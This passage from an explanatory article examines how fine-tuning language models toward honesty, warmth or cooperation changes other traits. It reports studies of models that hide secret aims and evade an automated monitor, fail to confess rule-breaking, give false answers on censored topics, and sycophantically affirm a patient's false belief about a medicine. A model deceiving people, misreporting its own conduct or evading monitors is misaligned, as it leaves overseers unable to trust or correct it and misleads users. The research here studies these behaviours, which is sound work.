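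To find out which kind of honesty had spread, Li and colleagues repeated the training with very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to admit errors according to the facts, it had to disown answers it believed, and the effect on hidden aims mostly disappeared. When they trained it to admit errors according to its own mistaken beliefs, much of the effect came back. This is good evidence, though from a single model, that training a model to report its beliefs carries over to reporting its aims, and that training it to match the facts does not.

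The edit did not change other kinds of dishonesty. The model pursued its secret aims as successfully as before and evaded an automated monitor just as often. If honesty includes fairness as HEXACO defines it, the edit missed a large part of the trait.

The edited model also followed the system prompt less often when a user gave conflicting instructions, down from 72 percent of the time to 61 percent. Confessing breaks an instruction to keep a secret, so a developer who wants confessions has already accepted some disobedience. But a model that ignores an instruction to answer in French hasn't become more honest, and that kind of disobedience is spillover under all five definitions. The drop in obedience also weakens the main result, since a less obedient model will give up secrets more easily. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it is the main cause of the result. They also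 warn that their model could read its aim in the prompt, while a model that acquired an aim in training might not be able to describe it.

OpenAI has tried a similar idea with reward training. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the time GPT-5 had to finish a task and then report whether it had broken OpenAI's policy. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, so the model lost no reward by admitting to cheating. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases, averaged over tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour. It would mean the model failed to confess about a ninth of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40 percent of cases, and almost half if it misbehaved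 in 10 percent.

VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* adds that a model can't confess to an error it believes is correct, and that most failed confessions come from confusion about ambiguous instructions. Confession training therefore does little for truthfulness. In both experiments the model reported on itself because someone asked, so neither shows that it would mention the deleted test unprompted, which the fourth definition requires.

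In these experiments, researchers or test designers gave the models something to hide. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese models that avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers about them. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers fine-tuned them on honest answers and confessions about unrelated subjects, then asked them 90 sensitive questions, ten times each. One small Qwen model's answers included 26 percent of the relevant facts before the training and 73 percent after it.

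Part of that gain may have nothing to do with honesty, because fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers, also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data did. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any fine-tuning may undo some of the censorship, much as Hunter and colleagues found that one of their models drifted back toward the version that had not been trained as an assistant. But fine-tuning on the same requests with answers written by DeepSeek made the models less honest, so the source of the answers also mattered. No method that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers.

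An earlier Anthropic study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, found a similar improvement. Generic honesty training raised honesty from 27 to 65 percent across five settings in which models say things they believe to be false.

Such results depend on the model believing the opposite of what it says. Many earlier test models fail this requirement, so Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 models for *Did you lie?* whose hidden beliefs they could verify. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe otherwise or may just produce the words by reflex. The team also surveyed seven families of such models and found only limited evidence of the contrary belief in most of them. An honesty edit that seems to fix one of these models may only be teaching it facts. The censored models are a better test in this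 respect, because they spotted falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did when Casademunt and colleagues asked them to judge their own answers as if another model had written them.

Training in the other direction suggests that dishonesty doesn't spread as easily. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning, which had nearly the same effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew led to only slightly more dishonesty on unrelated matters. Perhaps a model's honesty about its own conduct is a single trait, while its honesty about the world is not. If so, "honesty" may be one name for several separate dispositions, and a developer would need to train and test each one.

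### Whether the fall in narcissism counts

Hunter and colleagues' "honest-humble" edit is closest to the fifth definition. They count the resulting fall of 0.59 in narcissism as spillover, but whether it is spillover depends on how the target trait is defined.

| Target trait | Verdict on the fall in narcissism |
|---|---|
| Saying what is true | Spillover, except for any drop in false boasts |
| Saying what one believes | Spillover, except for boasts the model did not believe |
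| Admitting ignorance | Mostly spillover, though claiming to know less is intended |
| Volunteering errors and aims | Spillover, though not surprising, since vanity is a reason to hide mistakes |
| HEXACO Honesty-Humility | Mostly intended, because modesty is a facet |
| Straightforwardness, as in the Big Five | Spillover, because modesty is a separate facet of agreeableness |

The spillover in this table is mostly benign, since few people would object to a less narcissistic assistant. But a developer who only wanted the model to stop lying has also made it humbler, so it might no longer defend a correct answer when a user pushes back. She should test for that separately.

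Honesty-humility and narcissism seem to be separate traits rather than opposite ends of one, so there is a side effect to classify. If they were one trait, making a model more narcissistic should lower its honesty-humility by about as much as it raises its narcissism, but in the reverse edit honesty-humility fell by only 0.08. Training for power-seeking also left honesty-humility almost unchanged, at −0.04, although the forecast from human psychology was −0.74. The human evidence doesn't support a single trait either, since the correlation of −0.4 in people means that the two share only about 16 percent of their variance.

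The asymmetry is still compatible with an overlap. Suppose honesty-humility is the average of its four facets, and narcissism is the opposite of modesty alone. An edit that raises all four facets will lower narcissism. An edit that raises narcissism enough to lower modesty by 0.6 will lower the average by only 0.15, because the other three facets don't change. This would give roughly the pattern Hunter and colleagues found, but they report a single score for honest-humble, so their data can't confirm this explanation. A developer who scored each facet separately could check whether the narcissism edit lowers modesty but not sincerity.

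The two numbers are also less comparable than they look. The honest-humble edit failed on Qwen3.5-9B, so Hunter and colleagues excluded that run. The −0.59 therefore appears to rest on the other two models, whereas the narcissism edit worked on all three. The honest-humble edit probably failed because the model already scored near the maximum on honesty-humility. Three of the four other traits that fine-tuning could not raise in this model were agreeableness, care for the user and care for animals, which assistants usually already have plenty of. The excluded run could still be useful, because if narcissism fell there without a rise in honesty-humility, the fall is probably drift from the fine-tuning.

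The size of the fall is also uncertain because it comes from one run per model. On the logarithmic scale, a drop in narcissism from 5 to 2 points out of 100 counts as 0.82 before adjustment for the trait's spread, although few users would notice it. Finally, raising narcissism is not the exact reverse of lowering it, so a closer test would train models to be less narcissistic and see whether their honesty-humility rises.

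### More refusals and less confidence

After an honesty edit, a model may refuse more questions and sound less sure of its answers. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, an honest answer gives the model's best guess, so a refusal is never honest. On MASK, a refusal doesn't count as a lie, so it raises the score. The MASK team acknowledges in its LessWrong announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* that a completely evasive model would have a lying rate of zero, and that lies of omission count as evasion even though they mislead the user.

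Suppose a model under pressure is honest in 40 percent of cases, evasive in 20 percent and lies in 40 percent, for a MASK score of 60. One edit turns 30 points of lies into honest answers, and another turns the same 30 points into evasions. Both edited models score 90, but the second is still honest in only 40 percent of cases. Ren and colleagues report all three shares for the models they compare, and a developer should do the same. Their own honesty edits also need this check. Telling Llama-2-7B in the system prompt to be honest and truthful raised its score by 12.2 points, but the score doesn't show how much of that gain came from honesty and how much from evasion.

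Under the third definition, a refusal is a gain only on questions the model can't answer. Shi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the refusal rate on answerable questions from the rate on unanswerable ones. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, it admitted ignorance less often. The model retained information about its limits, because a simple classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations, and 60 steps of honesty training restored much of the lost behaviour.

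They then compared several ways of repairing the model. The results below are for questions about things that don't exist. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified.

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 35.5 | 13.8 |
| Repaired by a rival method, Rehearsal | 67.0 | 1.4 |
| Repaired by Shi and colleagues' method | 71.9 | 35.8 |

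The Rehearsal model has a high F1 but hardly distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions, with a gap of only 1.4 points. F1 can be high without this ability. If half of the questions on a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything has an F1 of 67, because it catches every unanswerable question and half of its refusals are justified. Shi and colleagues' own method does much better here, but on a test of questions with false premises its gap was 17.6 points, smaller than the 23.3 points of the model before any repair, so the extra refusals there are partly harmful.

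A fall in confidence needs a similar comparison with the model's accuracy. If a model is right 80 percent of the time and its stated confidence falls from 95 to 80 percent, the edit has made it more honest. If its confidence then falls to 60 percent, the model is misreporting its accuracy again, this time by understating it, and users may ignore good answers. Sounding humbler could still raise its score on a HEXACO modesty rubric, so a developer who uses that rubric should also check calibration.

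Ni and colleagues' results give some idea of how far calibrated confidence can spread. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict how often its repeated answers to a question would agree, which needs no human marking. They then adjusted these predictions with 1,000 marked answers. On five unfamiliar sets of questions, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent after training on the marked answers alone. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unlike the training questions, the two-stage method did better than training on marked answers alone, even when the latter used more than 560,000 of them. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, training that started from the model's own beliefs generalized better than training that started from the facts.

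This measure, called AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Lowering every score by 30 points would leave it unchanged, so the developer also needs to measure calibration error, which Ni and colleagues report as well. Their method freezes the model's original weights and produces the confidence as a separate number before the model answers. Unless the developer shows users that number, the replies will sound as sure as before.

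## Worked example: an edit toward warmth

People often give up some honesty to seem warm. They soften bad news, tell white lies and avoid contradicting a friend who is upset. Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that language models had learned this pattern from human writing, so that training a model to sound warmer would also make it less accurate. Their warmer models did make more mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase the warmth caused, and whether the mistakes count as spillover depends on how warmth is defined.

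### Five warmer models

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its replies lead users to think it means well, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The definition comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether someone intends to help or harm) and competence (whether they can carry out that intention).

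The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, with 3,667 replies, spread evenly over factual questions, advice, code, creative writing, refusals and other subjects. GPT-4o rewrote every reply under instructions to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a close friend, while keeping every fact unchanged. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The team then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B up to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

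The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and medicine (MedQA). The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, including 4.9 points on general knowledge and 8.4 on misconceptions. Some of the mistakes have nothing to do with pleasing anyone. For example, when asked for the deadliest war the United States stayed out of, the warm GPT-4o named World War II and added that the United States played a significant role in it.

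The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The researchers checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

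The most important check was a control with the opposite style. Ibrahim and colleagues had the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional, and trained three of the five models on them. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer mistakes than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the test conditions. Since the cold models had gone through the same kind of training, the researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' extra errors.

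### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that trained models to admit ignorance, used a different control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They made three versions of 15,870 conversations from the same donated collection. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote the replies using the warm instructions from the earlier study. In the third, the tone depended on the subject: direct for mathematics and facts, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and law, and warm for personal troubles. They fine-tuned three models of about eight billion weights on each version.

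The table averages the changes over the three models, calculated from their published scores. The first three rows are in percentage points and the last is on a five-point scale.

| Test | Replies left unchanged | Warm replies | Tone fitted to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
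| Empathy of counselling replies | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.38 |

The warm models lost about as much accuracy as those in the Nature study, but so did the models trained on unchanged replies. On some tests the unchanged replies did more damage. A DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82 percent to 55 percent after training on the unchanged replies, and to 59 percent after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss, a case of untargeted drift, to the mismatch between the long chats in the training data and the short questions in the tests.

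All three models trained to fit their tone to the subject scored higher than their warm counterparts on MASK, an honesty benchmark that measures whether a model's statements still match its beliefs under pressure. The differences were 28, 3 and 15 points.

### Why the two controls disagree

Both teams describe their control as a check for the effects of fine-tuning in general, but they mean different things by "neutral". One control uses ChatGPT's unchanged replies, which keep whatever friendliness and padding they had. The other uses cold replies without the reassurance and filler, which may teach a model to get to the point.

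Suppose that training on these conversations lowers a model's accuracy by 5 points whatever the tone, that a cold style raises it by 5 points, and that a warm style has no effect. The cold model would then match the original, and the warm model would be 5 points worse. Comparing the warm model only with the cold one would therefore suggest that warmth caused the loss. A control trained on the unchanged replies would show the same 5-point loss as the warm model, so warmth added nothing to it. This second comparison is also closer to the choice a developer faces when deciding whether to make an assistant warmer than it already is.

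Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open-weight models. More training on unsuitable data would probably do more damage, whatever its tone, and could hide a smaller effect of warmth.

Nobody can compare the two controls on a single model, because the only model in both studies, Llama-3.1-8B, has no cold version. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of GPT-4o and of models with 32 and 70 billion weights. Shi and colleagues used only small models, which fine-tuning may damage more easily.

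The tests differed too. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in their own words, and the judge marked an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right one. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for medicine and misconceptions, and required an exact match for general knowledge, so a chattier model could lose marks for its phrasing. Shi and colleagues also never added a wrong factual belief to a question, a condition in which Ibrahim and colleagues found one of the largest gaps. The sycophancy test Shi and colleagues used asks models to choose between opinions on philosophy, politics and research after the user has given a view. The unedited models went along with the user at least 93 percent of the time, which left almost no room for warmth training to make them worse.

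For a direct comparison, researchers would train cold, warm and unchanged versions of the same models on the same conversations, then test them on prompts with and without false beliefs.

### Where warmth still had a cost

Prompts provide evidence that doesn't depend on either control, because a prompt can't cause drift. In the Nature study, a system prompt asking for warmth cut accuracy by up to 14 points on one model and 12 on another when the user stated a false belief, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues compared nearly the same prompt with one that banned emotional language. The warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73 to 62 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's score on misconceptions from 74 to 58 percent. But it raised Llama's mathematics score from 39 to 65 percent, perhaps because a detailed prompt helps a weak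 model organize its reasoning. When the prompt asked for accuracy first and warmth second, both models did better on misconceptions than with no warmth at all.

Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples on subjects that matched their tests, in a warm version and a version with fitted tones. After warm training on this data, none of the three models lost more than 3 points on general knowledge, misconceptions or medicine. This is their best evidence that a model can become warmer without becoming less accurate, but they had no version in a neutral tone, so they can't separate the effect of the warm tone from that of the extra practice on the test subjects.

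The same warm models became less honest under pressure. Their MASK scores fell from 50 to 27 percent, from 31 to 22 percent and from 68 to 55 percent. The test has only 125 questions, so the 9-point fall could be chance, but the 23-point fall is unlikely to be. Fitted tones raised one model's score by 20 points and lowered the other two models' scores by 8 and 6 points. In a separate experiment, run only once, Shi and colleagues rewarded another small model mainly for empathy. Its counselling replies improved, but its scores on MASK and general knowledge each fell by about 6 points.

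These results suggest that a warm model may retain the right answer but be less likely to give it. But MASK scores are erratic. One model's score rose from 31 to 63 percent after training on unchanged ChatGPT replies.

The two studies also have different results for sad users. Shi and colleagues put an emotional sentence before or after test questions, and honesty on MASK rose in all six model versions they tried. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six. Unedited Llama's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes sent the user to a crisis line instead of answering. The warm version of Llama fell less, from 53 to 49 percent, possibly because its training data included medical questions.

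### Is affirming a false belief part of warmth?

The patient from earlier wants to combine ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablet. Ibuprofen can make many such tablets less effective, but the warm model agrees with her that the combination is fine.

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the good intent that users perceive. The patient will probably feel that the assistant is on her side, so the false agreement makes it seem warmer in the moment. But the definition also mentions trustworthiness, and a source that confirms people's mistakes doesn't deserve trust. If the developer wants trust that lasts after the patient talks to a pharmacist, the edit has raised one part of the target trait, friendliness, and lowered another. That would be a failure to produce the target trait, rather than intended generalization or spillover. If the developer only cares how the reply comes across, the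 false agreement is the target trait appearing where nobody wants it. Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate how warm the replies seemed, which fits this second reading better.

Their rewriting instructions suggest a different definition of warmth, because they ask for language that validates the user's feelings and forbid any change to the facts. Under this definition, telling the patient that constant headaches must be exhausting is warm, but endorsing her idea about ibuprofen is spillover. Defining warmth only as "validating language" would make the endorsement count as warm too.

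Warmth can also mean compassion, which is concern for someone's suffering and a wish to relieve it. A compassionate doctor would warn the patient about ibuprofen even if she didn't want to hear it. A model that falsely agrees with her on a medical question therefore fails to show the target trait, since its answer could leave her worse off. The mistake about World War II hurts nobody, so it is ordinary spillover. Some personality psychologists split agreeableness into compassion and politeness, and agreeing with someone to avoid friction looks more like politeness.

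In Costa and McCrae's NEO inventory, warmth is a facet of extraversion, alongside gregariousness and assertiveness. Someone who scores high on it is affectionate and makes friends easily. Such a person can still correct a friend, so on this definition all the errors are spillover. Even sympathy for a sad user isn't strictly part of the trait, because tender-mindedness is a facet of agreeableness.

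| Warmth means | More wrong answers to plain questions | Agreeing with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived good intent | Spillover into competence, or a failure of the target if trustworthy means reliable | The target trait where nobody wants it, or a failure of the target if trust has to last |
| Validating language | Spillover | Spillover if the definition covers only feelings; otherwise the target trait where nobody wants it |
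| Compassion | A failure of the target where the error could hurt someone; otherwise spillover | A failure of the target where the belief could hurt someone; otherwise spillover |
| A facet of extraversion | Spillover | Spillover |

The choice of definition affects only part of the Nature result. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models' when users stated a false belief, and 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion. Agreement with the user can therefore explain only about 4 of the 11 points. The rest are errors that warm models also make when there is nothing to agree with, and those are not a success under any of the four definitions.

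Agreeable warmth may be riskier than extraverted warmth. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model tends to be more sycophantic the more agreeable the persona it adopts, with a correlation of up to 0.87. A developer might therefore do better to aim for extraverted warmth and leave agreeableness alone. But when Kelkar and colleagues steered a Gemma model toward three accommodating roles (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator), its sycophancy hardly changed, so an accommodating character doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

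### Whether the warmth score measures warmth

To track warmth during training, Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to estimate how likely a text is after an opening like "My friend said" and after one like "The stranger said". The more likely the text is after the friendly opening compared with the other, the higher the score.

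Shi and colleagues compared the score with human ratings of empathy on a scale from 1 to 5. When replies were compared in pairs, the score's choice of the more empathetic reply matched the human ratings 31 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-4o, used as a judge, agreed with people 78 percent of the time.

The 31 percent is an average of two different results. When an empathetic reply and a detached one had similar lengths, the score matched human judgments 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the empathetic reply was paired with a short, neutral one, agreement fell to 12 percent. The score seems to favour short texts. In a small test with made-up replies, "Just OK." got the highest score, and the longest and most sympathetic reply got the lowest.

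The warm models in the Nature study wrote shorter answers than the originals, so part of the rise in their scores may reflect length. But the researchers used the score in a limited way, to choose how long to train, and people separately confirmed that the warm models' replies seemed warmer than the originals'. The training could therefore have worked even if the score ranks single replies badly. The score is still a poor basis for finer claims, such as that warmth levels off after two passes through the data, or that one model is warmer than another. For one of Shi and colleagues' models, the version with fitted tones got the highest warmth score but did worse than the unedited model on five of their six other empathy measures.

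The two teams also asked people about different things. Empathy is a response to someone's feelings, whereas SocioT Warmth is meant to detect the language of close relationships, and a friend might well text "Just OK." Agreement of 31 percent is therefore strong evidence that the score doesn't measure empathy, but weaker evidence that it doesn't measure closeness. Shi and colleagues' own judge of counselling replies is also limited. It is instructed not to confuse empathy with correctness, so a kind reply that misinforms a patient can get full marks.

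### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy raises the same problem, because an edit toward warmth may increase one form of it and not another. Ibrahim and colleagues count a model as sycophantic when it affirms a user's stated belief whether or not the belief is correct. They leave out motives such as wanting approval, which are hard to establish in a model. They ask each question with and without a wrong belief attached, so that questions the model gets wrong either way cancel out. They didn't test correct beliefs, so we can't tell from their result whether the model has become more willing to accept errors or now agrees with everything.

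*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement and from sycophantic praise. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, while agreeing with one who claims it is 6 is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are brilliant" is sycophantic praise, whatever the answer. The main experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance wouldn't be mistaken for sycophancy.

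They computed a steering vector for each behaviour and tested whether each could move alone. Their measure is a selectivity ratio, with all changes in percentage points:

selectivity = change in the target behaviour / max(1, largest change in either other behaviour)

If steering raises sycophantic agreement by 20 points, lowers genuine agreement by 2 and raises praise by 0.5, the selectivity is 20 / 2 = 10. The 1 in the formula prevents a tiny side effect from producing a very large ratio.

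In a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, steering toward praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the selectivity ratio was 14.3 for praise, 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement. The last ratio is just below the 3 that Vennemeyer and colleagues require to call steering at a given layer selective.

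These are good grounds for scoring agreement and praise separately after a warmth edit. The evidence for separating sycophantic from genuine agreement is weaker. In longer conversations in which a user kept pressing a false assumption, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in earlier, while steering toward genuine agreement barely did. But both made it change its position more often, by 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation respectively. The selectivity ratio of 14 also covers only two other behaviours, so it doesn't rule out side effects on anything else, such as accuracy on medical questions.

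Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as support for the user that goes too far. The definition has three conditions: the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves; the model shifts toward it; and the shift damages the model's honesty or reasoning, for example by dropping a needed correction. Warmth and empathy alone don't qualify, and the model need not say anything false. If a student says her adviser is overreacting and her paper is ready for a top conference, a model that agrees without looking into it is sycophantic, even if the paper later gets in.

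This definition suits a warmth edit well because it leaves room for kindness. It also distinguishes between the Nature results, since agreeing with a false belief counts as sycophancy but the mistake about World War II does not, because the user had expressed no view. Applying the definition takes judgment, though. Three annotators tried it on 48 examples, and their agreement on the final label was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had expressed a belief or preference.

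### Scoring sympathy and accuracy separately

Some sycophancy tests count any acknowledgment of a user's feelings as a fault. Training against such a test could produce a model that corrects users but never comforts them. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to avoid this. A simulated user exchanges five messages each way with the model and pushes back as a person might. A judge model then gives the conversation two scores. One covers sycophancy and has seven rules, such as holding a position under pressure, changing it when the user brings new evidence, and keeping praise in proportion. The other covers what they call calibrated validation, and its three rules are to acknowledge what the user shared, to represent it accurately, and to leave personal decisions to the user. A model that calls a mildly frustrated user "traumatized" breaks the accuracy rule.

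Suppose the patient says she is worn out by headaches and is sure ibuprofen is fine with her tablet. The four definitions classify possible replies as follows.

| Reply | Ibrahim and colleagues | Vennemeyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Pulipaka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizes, then corrects her | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Passes both scores |
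| Agrees with her and ignores the headaches | Sycophantic | Sycophantic agreement, if the model knows better | Sycophantic | Fails both |
| Sympathizes, calls her a medical genius, then corrects her | Not sycophantic | Sycophantic praise | Not sycophantic unless the praise misleads her | Fails on sycophancy |
| Corrects her and ignores the headaches | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Fails on validation |

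The problem with the last reply shows up only on the benchmark with two scores, though a developer trying to make a model warmer would surely want to know about it.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that eight widely used models tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure. Prompts that told the models to put accuracy first reduced this sycophancy, but the models then failed more often to acknowledge what users were going through. This is the warmth trade-off in reverse, with an edit toward accuracy making the models less sympathetic. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement.

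The failure rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. A single judge model also gives both scores, so one score may influence the other (a halo effect).

The trade-off may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on replies that disagree warmly, as a skilled therapist might. Shi and colleagues tried something similar by including firm replies to mistaken users in their smaller training set. Llama-3.1-8B then resisted the user's opinion in only 9.6 percent of cases, up from 3.7 percent.

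## Reaching a verdict when definitions disagree

A developer can't delay a model's release until everyone agrees on what honesty or warmth is. She can often still decide whether a change is acceptable, because people who disagree about whether it is part of the trait may agree that they don't want it.

Whether a change is welcome depends on what the model is for and whom the change could hurt, not on whether it counts as part of the trait. Praising the mathematician's bravery is part of warmth, but it is still a nuisance. The drop in narcissism after an edit toward truthfulness is outside the edited trait, yet most people would welcome it.

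### From scores to a decision

The developer can work in this order:

1. Before training, write down the boundary and, for each trait in the battery, the smallest change that matters.
2. Score the model before and after the edit, and set aside the changes that are clearly too small to matter.
3. Sort the rest into changes inside the trait, expected companions, and changes outside it that she did not expect.
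4. Decide separately whether anyone wants each change.

The smallest change that matters should depend on the consequences of the change. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask the assistant to help them hurt someone, and it refuses 99 percent of them. If the refusal rate falls by one percentage point, it helps another 100 people a month. She might set the limit at half a point for this trait and at ten points for humour. The limit on refusals can apply only to decreases, since she would welcome any increase.

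An expected companion is spillover that she predicted before the edit.

As a last step, the researcher can show a colleague pairs of answers from before and after the edit without naming the target trait, so the colleague can't excuse a bad answer as a sign that the edit worked. The colleague's judgement and the researcher's own together suggest what to do.

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the trait | Keep it | Limit where the trait appears, or choose a narrower trait |
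| Expected companion | Keep it and tell users | Weigh it against the benefit of the edit |
| Outside and unexpected | Keep it, but find out what caused it | Repair the edit or abandon it |

### Three readings of one cooperation edit

An edit by Hunter and colleagues is a good test of this procedure. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised the cooperation score in all three of their models but had the side effects described earlier, including more help for users who wanted to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a specific person or group. A typical case might be a user who wants a rival fired.

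The paper describes only five of the 24 traits in words, and cooperation isn't one of them. In ordinary use, cooperation can mean going along with what others ask or having regard for their interests. A third meaning comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals. The foundation wants AI systems that bring about mutually beneficial outcomes even when others try to exploit them, and it distinguishes this from pure altruism. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that always cooperates in this game is easy to exploit.

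| Average change in the three models | If cooperation means going along with requests | If it means regard for others' interests | If it means mutual benefit without being exploited | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More help with harming someone (+0.84) | Inside: the trait generalized | Failure of the target | Outside | No |
| More punitive (+0.62) | Outside | Outside | Inside if it deters cheating, otherwise outside | Depends on the use |
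| Less agreeable (−0.52) | Outside; a developer would expect a rise | Outside; a developer would expect a rise | Outside | Probably not |
| Less care for the user (−0.52) | Outside | Failure of the target | Failure of the target if the user is the partner | No |

On the first reading, the edit succeeded, and the result is dangerous. On the second, the edit missed its target, since a model with more regard for others would care more about the user and refuse to help hurt anyone. It also spilled over into punitiveness. On the third, the verdict depends largely on what the model punishes. Withholding help from a partner who broke an agreement is very different from recommending harsh sentences for shoplifters, and the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that punitiveness can support cooperation or lead to conflict, depending on the context.

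In the factor analysis by Hunter and colleagues, cooperation scores grouped with honesty-humility and rule-based ethics, not with agreeableness and care for the user. The judge may therefore have been scoring something like keeping agreements rather than kindness. This helps explain what the scores measure, but it can't settle what a developer should mean by cooperation.

Cooperation and regard for others may also be connected in models. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own winnings in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to betray the opponent. It then behaved more selfishly on other tests, including one in which a player decides how much money to share. They trained the model away from cooperation, so the result doesn't establish that training toward cooperation would make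 a model kinder.

Even on the first reading, the evidence that cooperation itself generalized is weaker than it looks in the table. Fine-tuning for risk-taking raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, and fine-tuning for spitefulness raised it by 1.2. Spitefulness training also raised punitiveness by 0.65, almost exactly as much as cooperation training did. Spite and cooperation have little in common under any definition, so part of the change probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

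Untargeted drift in one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, supports this. It raised the model's compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered its care for the user by 0.99. Even if the other two models didn't drift, Qwen's drift would account for about 0.33 of the 0.52 fall in care and 0.19 of the 0.84 rise in compliance. A developer who saw these results in her own tests should train a copy on neutral answers before concluding anything about cooperation.

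She can still decide whether to release the model. It is now more willing to help people hurt others and shows less care for the user, and none of the three definitions counts either change as a success. That is enough to hold the model back, regardless of what cooperation means or how much of the change is drift.

The definition matters more for choosing a fix. If she meant going along with requests, the model learned roughly what she asked for, and she should ask for something else. If she meant regard for others, the model learned the wrong thing from her examples or rubric, and she should rewrite them.

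### Reporting a result that depends on the definition

Scientists have a similar problem when they can analyse the same data in several reasonable ways. They may choose one way of excluding outliers and one statistical model, and never learn that other choices would have reversed the result. In a multiverse analysis, they run every defensible combination and report all the results. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, give an example in which three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three models and two estimation methods produce 36 results. Similarly, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, recommend listing the analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then displaying their results in a graph.

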